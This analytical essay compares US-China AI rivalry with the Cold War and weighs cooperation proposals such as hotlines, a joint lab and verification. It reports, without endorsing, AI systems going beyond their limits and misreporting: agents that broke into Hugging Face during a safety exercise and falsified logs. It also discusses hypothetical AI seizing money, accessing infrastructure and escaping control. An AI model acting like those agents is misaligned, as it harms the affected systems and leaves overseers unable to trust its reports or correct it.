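The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, said in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?*, an interview from September 2026, "I don't think there is a finish line." He compared frontier models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver cares whether a car does 500 miles an hour or 400, but 100 is enough for nearly everyone else. He expects the group that needs the very best model to keep shrinking.

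Furman also doubts that AI companies can lock in their customers as Facebook did. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone who uses ChatGPT loses nothing if a friend uses Claude, and switching between them is fairly easy. He thinks it is almost impossible to stop knowledge in this field from crossing borders, so Chinese and American developers will copy each other's advances. The effect on the economy as a whole comes from how people use AI in their jobs, which depends much less on who reached the frontier first.

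China's government seems to be making a similar bet. Its AI Plus programme of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, although it is unclear what the figures measure. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this emphasis partly to official policy and partly to constraints on the industry. Companies short of advanced chips have good reason to compete on efficiency and adoption.

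The space race supports only part of this argument, since most countries got services without the ability to provide them, and governments held back what was militarily useful. Furman also acknowledges that coming second has disadvantages. The country that hosts the leading companies gets the wealth that their shares create, and in cybersecurity and military espionage, he said, "the second best just may not work".

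### When a short lead could be decisive

The case for racing is hardest to rebut in Furman's exception. Knowledge that arrives late does not help a country that has already lost a war or had to accept rules it cannot change.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a lead in AI would put projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) quotes the passage in *The Race to What?* and disputes it.

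To see how a few months could matter so much, suppose that the capability of AI systems doubles every d months. A country with a lead of m months then has systems that are

2^(m/d)

times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead is worth a factor of 1.4. If AI systems speed up research until capability doubles every two months, the same six months are worth a factor of 8. These numbers are invented, and no single quantity captures what an AI system can do. But the formula shows why people who expect AI to automate its own development are so afraid of being slightly behind.

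A state with a more capable model still has to turn it into military power. Bauschard points out that drones need minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines. He argues that a lead matters only if it defeats the other side's countermeasures, works at scale and outlasts the next model release. Nobody has publicly shown an AI lead that meets all these conditions. Bauschard also notes that Amodei warns of AI systems escaping human control but assumes that Chinese systems will obey their government.

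The closest historical test is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from July 1945 until August 1949, a far longer lead than anyone now claims in AI. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. This is fairly strong evidence that a temporary monopoly on a weapon does not automatically give a country control over its rivals. But the United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders were very reluctant to use them. A government might be less reluctant to launch a cyberattack that disabled an enemy's defences without killing many people, and such an attack would need no new factories.

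The evidence is mixed on whether an early leader can set lasting rules. American control of INTELSAT faded, but Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, has been harder to escape. Liu and Widder found that engineers on the Chinese website Zhihu who cheered R1's success also noted that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA. An early leader can evidently set a standard that a rival keeps using for years, even while the rival's government tries to become self-reliant.

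### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be before they felt safe, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that, in practice, they want it to be as large as possible.

She thinks much of the fear rests on weak evidence. Americans cite China's huge electricity supply, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Americans also worry about Chinese researchers going home, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang estimates that the United States is six to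 nine months ahead in models and has about seven times China's computing capacity.

The United States could stop racing to the Moon once its astronauts had landed, because the Soviet Union could no longer get there first. If advocates of an AI race never say how large a lead would be enough, their argument can justify racing indefinitely.

### Racing from level, and racing from in front

A country should not necessarily race for a decisive advantage, even if one is possible. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to call off the race.

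Their reasoning can be put in numbers. If p is the chance of winning, W the value of winning and L the value of losing, racing is worth

p × W + (1 − p) × L

Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth −200 and a truce is worth 20. At even odds, racing is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200, or −50, so the truce is much better. Racing is better only if the chance of winning is above about 73 per cent.

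A rival might also break the truce in secret and win. If the chance of that is c, the truce is worth 20 × (1 − c) − 200 × c. At even odds, the truce still beats racing if c is below about 32 per cent. The case for a truce therefore depends on whether each side can tell if the other is cheating.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has no fixed end, and that each extra bit of lead may be worth more than the last. They call this momentum. In their example, AI that is 5 per cent better than a rival's brings in an extra 5 per cent of world output, while AI that is 10 per cent better brings in 20 per cent. These figures fit

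gain = 0.2 × lead²

With this formula, a country that moves from level with its rival to 1 per cent ahead gains 0.2 per cent, while one that moves from 9 to 10 per cent ahead gains 3.8 per cent. A country that is level therefore gains little from its effort, particularly if the rival matches it, and a country that is already ahead gains more. News that China had caught up would then be a reason for the United States to race less, but Washington took R1 as a reason to race more.

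The weakness of this argument is that the United States is probably ahead of China. If so, it has some reason to press on under the momentum model, as Goldstein and Salib accept for a country that is already winning. Even near a tie, a government may think the first steps are worth taking because larger gains could follow.

But a growing lead is also dangerous, because the country that is behind may strike before it is too late. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort. This is speculation, but it marks another difference from Apollo. A Moon landing threatened nobody, so the Soviet Union had no reason to go to war to prevent one.

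### Who gains from the comparison

Many critics think the race story survives because it is useful. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's suggestions to the government for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen's investment firm warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

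Liu and Widder describe a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and the results seem to confirm the race, which leads to more such claims. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. Nvidia had made a weaker chip for China because of American export rules, and DeepSeek trained a good model on it. A US House committee took this as a sign that the controls were leaking, while the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet took it as proof that they had failed. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes further and calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" that sells an unpopular technology.

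The argument for racing can be right even if it profits the people who make it, and Transformer accepts that some of them are sincere. Furman thinks it is part sincerity and part "convenient rationalization". He says that in cyber and military uses, a system's value does depend on how it compares with the rival's. Critics of the argument have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also gave money to CSET and RAND, two research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy. Motives matter most when nobody else can check a claim, as with Altman's account of a secret Chinese project.

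### China's rejection of the race picture

Three days after the Action Plan came out, Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and offered to share China's advances. ZNetwork compares his offer with one Kennedy made to Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961. Less than two weeks after announcing the Moon goal, Kennedy asked him, "Why don't we do it together?" Americans who cite Kennedy as a model for racing tend to leave out his offer.

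Chinese state publications also reject the word "race". In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the official magazine *Beijing Review*, the social scientist Edemilson Paraná (2026) grants that the rivalry is real but argues that it can escalate without either government wanting it to. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese progress then persuades Washington that it needs more restrictions.

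A country that is behind and short of chips gains from persuading the leader to relax. China also wants to lead, and said so in its 2017 plan. When R1 appeared, the state news agency Xinhua celebrated it as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front.

China can aim to lead the AI industry without racing to AGI. The AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has not visibly tried to pool the country's computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would need to.

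Published plans are limited evidence, since the Soviet Union long kept silent about its own Moon programme. The data centres for a crash programme would be harder to hide than a plan, but an American official still has some reason to be cautious. American wording has also had effects in China. Transformer reported that at a meeting in Shanghai just after the Action Plan appeared, a Chinese participant said its line about a race for global dominance had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

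## Does Cold War scientific cooperation show that rivals can cooperate on AI?

People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI cite different Cold War episodes from those cited by people who want to win a race. Their examples are the Pugwash meetings, the joint measurement of nuclear tests, the emergency hotline and the space station. They propose everything from regular meetings of professors to a laboratory run by both governments. The Cold War record supports the modest proposals much better than the ambitious ones.

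### Scientists who ask for red lines

On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western AI researchers met in Beijing for the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those present. All three have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The group called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power or deceive their makers. It also wanted to ban systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

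The group's statement says that coordination among scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War, and that humanity needs to coordinate again. Bengio, who signed it, said the leading countries in AI "need to collaborate to better understand and mitigate those risks". The claim about governments is better supported than the one about scientists. Governments agreed on a hotline and limits to nuclear testing, but historians still dispute how much the scientists' meetings contributed.

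In these dialogues, much as in Pugwash, participants speak for themselves, but some can reach people in power. On the second day in Beijing, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers. Signatories have included former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu and, at a later meeting in Venice, a researcher at Anthropic. Otherwise, the American companies that build frontier models have been largely absent. Neither government has adopted the red lines.

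### Hinton's proposal to share safety research

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton went further and proposed that each country do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results with everyone (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He compared developing AI to raising a tiger cub, which is safe only if the owner can be sure it will not want to kill anyone when it grows up. He thinks any country that found a good method would be "very happy to share it", because no government wants AI to take over.

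In his speech, Hinton pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to prevent nuclear war even at the height of their rivalry. He also argued that making AI benevolent and making it more intelligent probably require different techniques, so a country could share its techniques for making AI benevolent without sharing those that make it more intelligent.

Hinton's proposal is more like the American hints about locks on nuclear weapons than like a joint project. By Jeffrey Ding's reasoning about those locks, much would depend on how complex the method for making AI benevolent is, and nobody yet knows whether a reliable method would be simple.

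### A laboratory owned by both sides

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that disarmament would not work for AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, so both sides gain something from a limit. But a frontier model can do both civilian and military work, so a country that gave it up would also lose the medicines and inventions it might produce. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could give its model to the other, and neither would have a military advantage. However, a government might keep a better model secret and share a worse one.

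They propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one called "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it to keep it the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

Dividing computing power equally would cost the United States a great deal, since by Dan Wang's estimate it has about seven times China's capacity. If the same ratio holds for the chips that run models, the two countries have 7 units and 1 unit. An equal split would give each of them 4, so the United States would have to hand over

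3 / 7 ≈ 43 per cent

of its capacity. It has been doing the opposite, most recently with the rule of 16 November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies.

A joint laboratory would not end the problem of secret models either. If one country built a better model outside it, that country would be ahead again, so each government would still need to know what the other was doing elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib can reply that a secret project would struggle to beat a laboratory with most of both countries' talent and money. That is a good answer once the laboratory exists, but governments that distrust each other would first have to commit that talent and money.

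At the Geneva summit of 1985, Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries would help each other against an invasion from space, and Gorbachev agreed. The same summit led to ITER, an international fusion project that is probably the closest precedent for a joint AI laboratory. Fusion power was decades away in 1985, so no country gave up a commercial or military lead by joining, whereas companies already make money from AI models and armies already use them. ITER is also years behind schedule, and a joint AI laboratory that moved at a similar pace would not stay the best in the world for long.

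### A "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" usually refers to a publicly funded centre where researchers could use more computing power than a university can afford. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, discusses an international computing cluster for safety research. Some of this research needs very large models, and sharing a cluster would save money, as sharing CERN and the space station did. Participants could also use it to test ways of checking what a computer is doing.

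CERN is a better precedent for cooperation between allies than between rivals. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, none of them in the Soviet bloc, and Soviet physicists came later as guests. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A shared AI cluster would need a similar rule, but the same chips can train a model for safety research or for an army, so its managers would have to monitor every large computing job to enforce it.

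### Roach's space station

The economist Stephen Roach wants the United States and China to model their scientific cooperation on the International Space Station. In *From Russia With Love*, he argues that the station's partnership survived the Russian invasions of Ukraine because neither partner could run the station alone, because the crews and controllers came to see themselves as one team, and because leaving would have been very expensive. He proposes joint laboratories and shared data for large projects in AI, quantum computing and fusion. He also wants a binding science agreement to replace the one that politicians must renew every five years.

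Roach is right about what kept the station going, but there is much less of it in AI. One reader points out in a reply to his essay that the station was a single project with a clear boundary and high sunk costs, while AI is an industry, a military capability and a set of supply chains. The reader expects the United States and China to develop two technology systems that partly overlap.

A joint AI project would be easier to leave than the International Space Station, because either partner could copy the finished model and go, while neither the United States nor Russia could detach its half of the station and use it as before. A shared data centre would be harder to leave, but the host country could lock the other one out.

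### Hotlines and advance warnings

A more modest proposal would not change either country's research. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests that the two countries either set up a new hotline for AI accidents or agree to use existing lines. His models are the American-Soviet hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement in which the two governments promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some missile launches. Before the hotline, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages by telegram, and the ambassador later recalled worrying that the messenger would stop on the way.

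Ruhl imagines an American military drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. American officers would need to tell China that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In his other example, a civilian AI system in a third country starts collecting money and trying to enter systems connected to critical infrastructure, and the American and Chinese governments might have only minutes to respond. He also suggests that each side could warn the other before a very large training run.

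War on the Rocks (2026) treats such steps as confidence-building measures, which neither slow AI development nor change who is ahead. American leaders used the hotline to Moscow during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. The article also says that Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026 because of false intelligence that an AI system had produced. A hotline requires only that both sides want to avoid an accidental war, so the Cold War comparison is stronger for a hotline than for a joint laboratory.

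### Private companies hold the knowledge

When American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, the two governments owned the bombs and the test sites and employed most of the scientists. Companies build today's frontier AI models, so a government may not know about an accident in time to report it. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to a Reuters report quoted by VOA, the American government's broadcaster. According to OpenAI's report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Washington could not have told Chinese officials who was responsible if they had asked during that week.

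The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Companies have reasons to resist, since a report may bring lawsuits and frighten customers.

The best reply to this objection is that governments already impose such duties on airlines and banks. Private groups can also move faster than governments. The American environmentalists, for example, got seismometers into Kazakhstan two years before the official measurements. Developers in both countries have also made voluntary safety promises. Cooperation on AI accidents therefore needs new domestic laws, which take time but which both governments are able to pass.

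### Safety research can make models more capable

Hinton's proposal depends on separating safety from ability, but some of the most successful safety methods have improved both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kinds they prefer. This reduces harmful answers, but it also makes the model much more useful, and helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. A laboratory that shared an improvement to the method would probably help its competitors build more useful models.

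Sharing techniques for safety tests poses a similar problem, because the same techniques can improve a model's performance. To find out whether a model can help design a weapon, testers have to get the best performance out of it. One way to do this is to tell the model to "think step by step", which researchers found greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers have since built the instruction into their systems.

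Bucknall and his colleagues reply that the risk depends on the subject. They rated four areas of AI safety work by the chance that cooperation would advance AI generally, help the rival catch up or get ahead, expose other secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. One area was verification, which means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Another was protocols, which are written procedures and standards, including a common definition of an AI incident.

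| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |

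Protocols seem the safest area for rivals to cooperate on because they mostly record common knowledge. Shared infrastructure, including the "CERN for AI", seems the riskiest because a rival could misuse the computers or hide a flaw in the software. Evaluations can reveal what a government knows about biological weapons or weaknesses in its own networks.

The ratings are the judgement of experts, several of whom favour cooperation. Siddiqui and another co-author work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues. The paper also doesn't assess how much cooperation in each area would achieve. Under the inequality for sharing nuclear safety methods, even low-risk sharing is justified only if the expected benefit is larger than the risk, and sharing a procedure that both sides already follow may bring little benefit. Still, the paper gives a fairly convincing answer to the claim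 that all safety work is too dangerous to share. It also suggests that Hinton's proposal to share the most powerful safety methods is riskier than a common standard for reporting accidents.

### Copying is easy and checking is hard

In the 1970s satellites could count missile silos, and a government could not move one to another country overnight. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each they take up

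671 billion × 1 byte = 671 gigabytes

which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who finds no forbidden model in a data centre has learned very little about what its owners have stored elsewhere.

People who think governments can verify an AI agreement would look for the computers instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a file. Bucknall and his colleagues describe research on confirming how much computing a training run used without revealing the model. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance what the other could see.

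This reply only partly succeeds. The methods are at an early stage, and inspectors in a data centre might also learn how its security works. A rival that helped design the checking software could hide a weakness in it, although the designers could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors would also learn little about a stolen or distilled model by counting chips, because running a model takes far less computing than training it.

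The objection is strongest against limits on AI development and the joint laboratory, where a side that cheated could gain a lasting advantage. It hardly applies to a hotline, because neither side has to trust the other enough to disarm, though a government that wrongly denies an accident may still do great harm.

### The two governments see different dangers

By the 1960s, American and Soviet leaders had both seen what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas no AI system has taken over, and experts disagree about whether one could. At the summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to War on the Rocks, the Chinese government worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule as well as international security. Treasury Secretary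 Scott Bessent has described Chinese models as a danger because attackers use them against computer networks.

Hinton would answer that governments can cooperate on AI without agreeing about everything. They disagree about spying and propaganda because one side's gain is the other's loss, but both would lose if AI escaped human control. His answer is weak because a government won't give anything up to prevent this unless it believes in the danger.

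Cold War leaders also disagreed at first about what was dangerous. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, not to build missile defences, because they would push each side to build more missiles. Kosygin replied angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral", according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a 2024 newsletter article. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting those defences. Such disagreements can end, although here both countries had spent years building the weapons they were arguing about.

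### The failures people leave out

An argument for cooperation that lists the hotline, the Apollo-Soyuz flight and the space station draws only on cases that worked. Writers mention successes more often than failures, which makes joint projects look more successful than they were. As a hypothetical example, suppose governments attempted 100 joint projects and 20 succeeded. If later writers mention 80 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, they will mention 16 successes and 8 failures. Two thirds of the projects they mention will have worked, though only a fifth of all the projects did.

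Essays about AI seldom mention several failures of cooperation between rivals. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 agreed on a monitoring network that nobody built. Neither Kennedy's proposed joint Moon flight nor the planned shuttle visit to a Soviet station took place. American and Chinese weapons scientists got on well for years but never reached the work on warhead safety that mattered most. ChinaTalk adds the Paris summit of 1960, which collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. It cites the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's argument that Khrushchev had been close to seeking better relations, but that Eisenhower humiliated him by publicly defending the flights.

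Ruhl is more careful about this than many advocates. He admits that hotlines are hard to evaluate, because most messages are secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without one. He also says Chinese leaders have a history of ignoring such lines, including when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. But secrecy can also hide successes. The public learned only later that in 2020 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, had reassured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to attack.

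Critics of cooperation also choose their examples selectively, because a theft such as that of the W-88 warhead design is much easier to cite than a war that cooperation may have prevented.

### Did cooperation bring restraint or follow it?

Even a complete list of successes would not show whether cooperation made the rivals more careful. Drawing on the historian Hal Brands, ChinaTalk argues that the superpowers began serious negotiations to limit their weapons only when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, and that neither side would have held back before then. It makes the same argument about AI, where new abilities arrive every few months instead of every decade or so. The article calls it "absurd" to think that either country would restrain itself before progress has clearly levelled off.

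In May 2026, Bessent said he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI at all if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In his view, the United States is talking because it is ahead and can promote its own practices and values. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder.

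The Cold War dates suggest that ChinaTalk and Bessent are both partly right, because they are discussing different kinds of agreement. In 1963, when the hotline opened, the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The first treaties limiting missiles came in 1972, when the two were roughly equal. A government could therefore agree to talk in an emergency while it was far ahead or far behind, but it would not accept limits on its main weapons until it had little to gain from building more.

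The hotline also came soon after the Cuban missile crisis, when fear had already made both leaders more cautious. The hotline could not have caused that caution, but it gave them a way to act on it in later crises. A 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents between warships is somewhat better evidence that such measures can outlast good relations. The two navies still held the agreement's yearly review meetings in the early 1980s, after détente had collapsed.

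### The agreement of September 2026

The American and Chinese governments first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed at a higher level in 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI alongside trade in New York before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

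The White House released a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. In the vaguer Chinese account, quoted by War on the Rocks, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse. A few days later, China described the dialogue as an important pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

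In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In October, experts gave VOA some answers. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country should count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

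### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

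Exchanging test methods is riskier than it may sound. Officials who only compare procedures, such as who tests a model and at what stage, stay within the protocols that Bucknall and his colleagues consider safest. But sharing techniques for bringing out dangerous abilities counts as cooperation on evaluations, which they consider riskier.

The incident channel was not yet working on 16 November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials had mostly been contacting each other directly.

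Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from American public radio, says he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

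It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The leaders discussed AI, and their governments may count that conversation as the exchange, but news reports on the summit do not seem to mention a separate session of the dialogue. By comparison, China's commerce ministry announced that another new body, the Board of Trade, had met for the first time, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

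### Human control of military AI

Bessent gave the most specific account of what the two leaders had agreed. On 20 November, according to The Straits Times, he told CNBC that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that both sides agreed not to launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's published remarks about human control do not mention the armed forces.

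Bessent's two phrases also mean different things. A rule about all military decisions would cover a drone choosing its own target, but a rule about launching major operations would let a general order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's report that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would then be involved in each decision without really making it.

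An unwritten understanding can still be useful. Officials in both countries can cite it when they argue against giving weapons more autonomy, and they can use the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons as a basis for further agreements. But each government can interpret the understanding as it likes, and neither has offered a way to verify compliance.

### The nearest precedent

The steps taken in 2026 most resemble the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accident agreement. They do not yet involve scientists exchanging results, as the fusion and polio researchers did, or a shared machine like the space station. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). American presidents wanted much the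 same from the hotline with the Soviet Union, which did not slow the building of missiles.

The Cold War agreements were much more precise. The hotline agreement of June 1963 specified the teleprinters at each end and the cable route between Washington and Moscow, and the hotline was working ten weeks later. The 1971 agreement listed what each side had to report, including any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. On 16 November the AI channel was seven weeks old, so it was not yet late compared with the hotline, but the governments had published neither a design for it nor a list of incidents to report.

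Bessent's understanding on military AI is closer to a declaration of principle. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the leaders of China, Russia and the United States repeated the sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Unlike Bessent's understanding, the 1985 statement was in writing. It limited no weapons, but two years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let inspectors verify their elimination.
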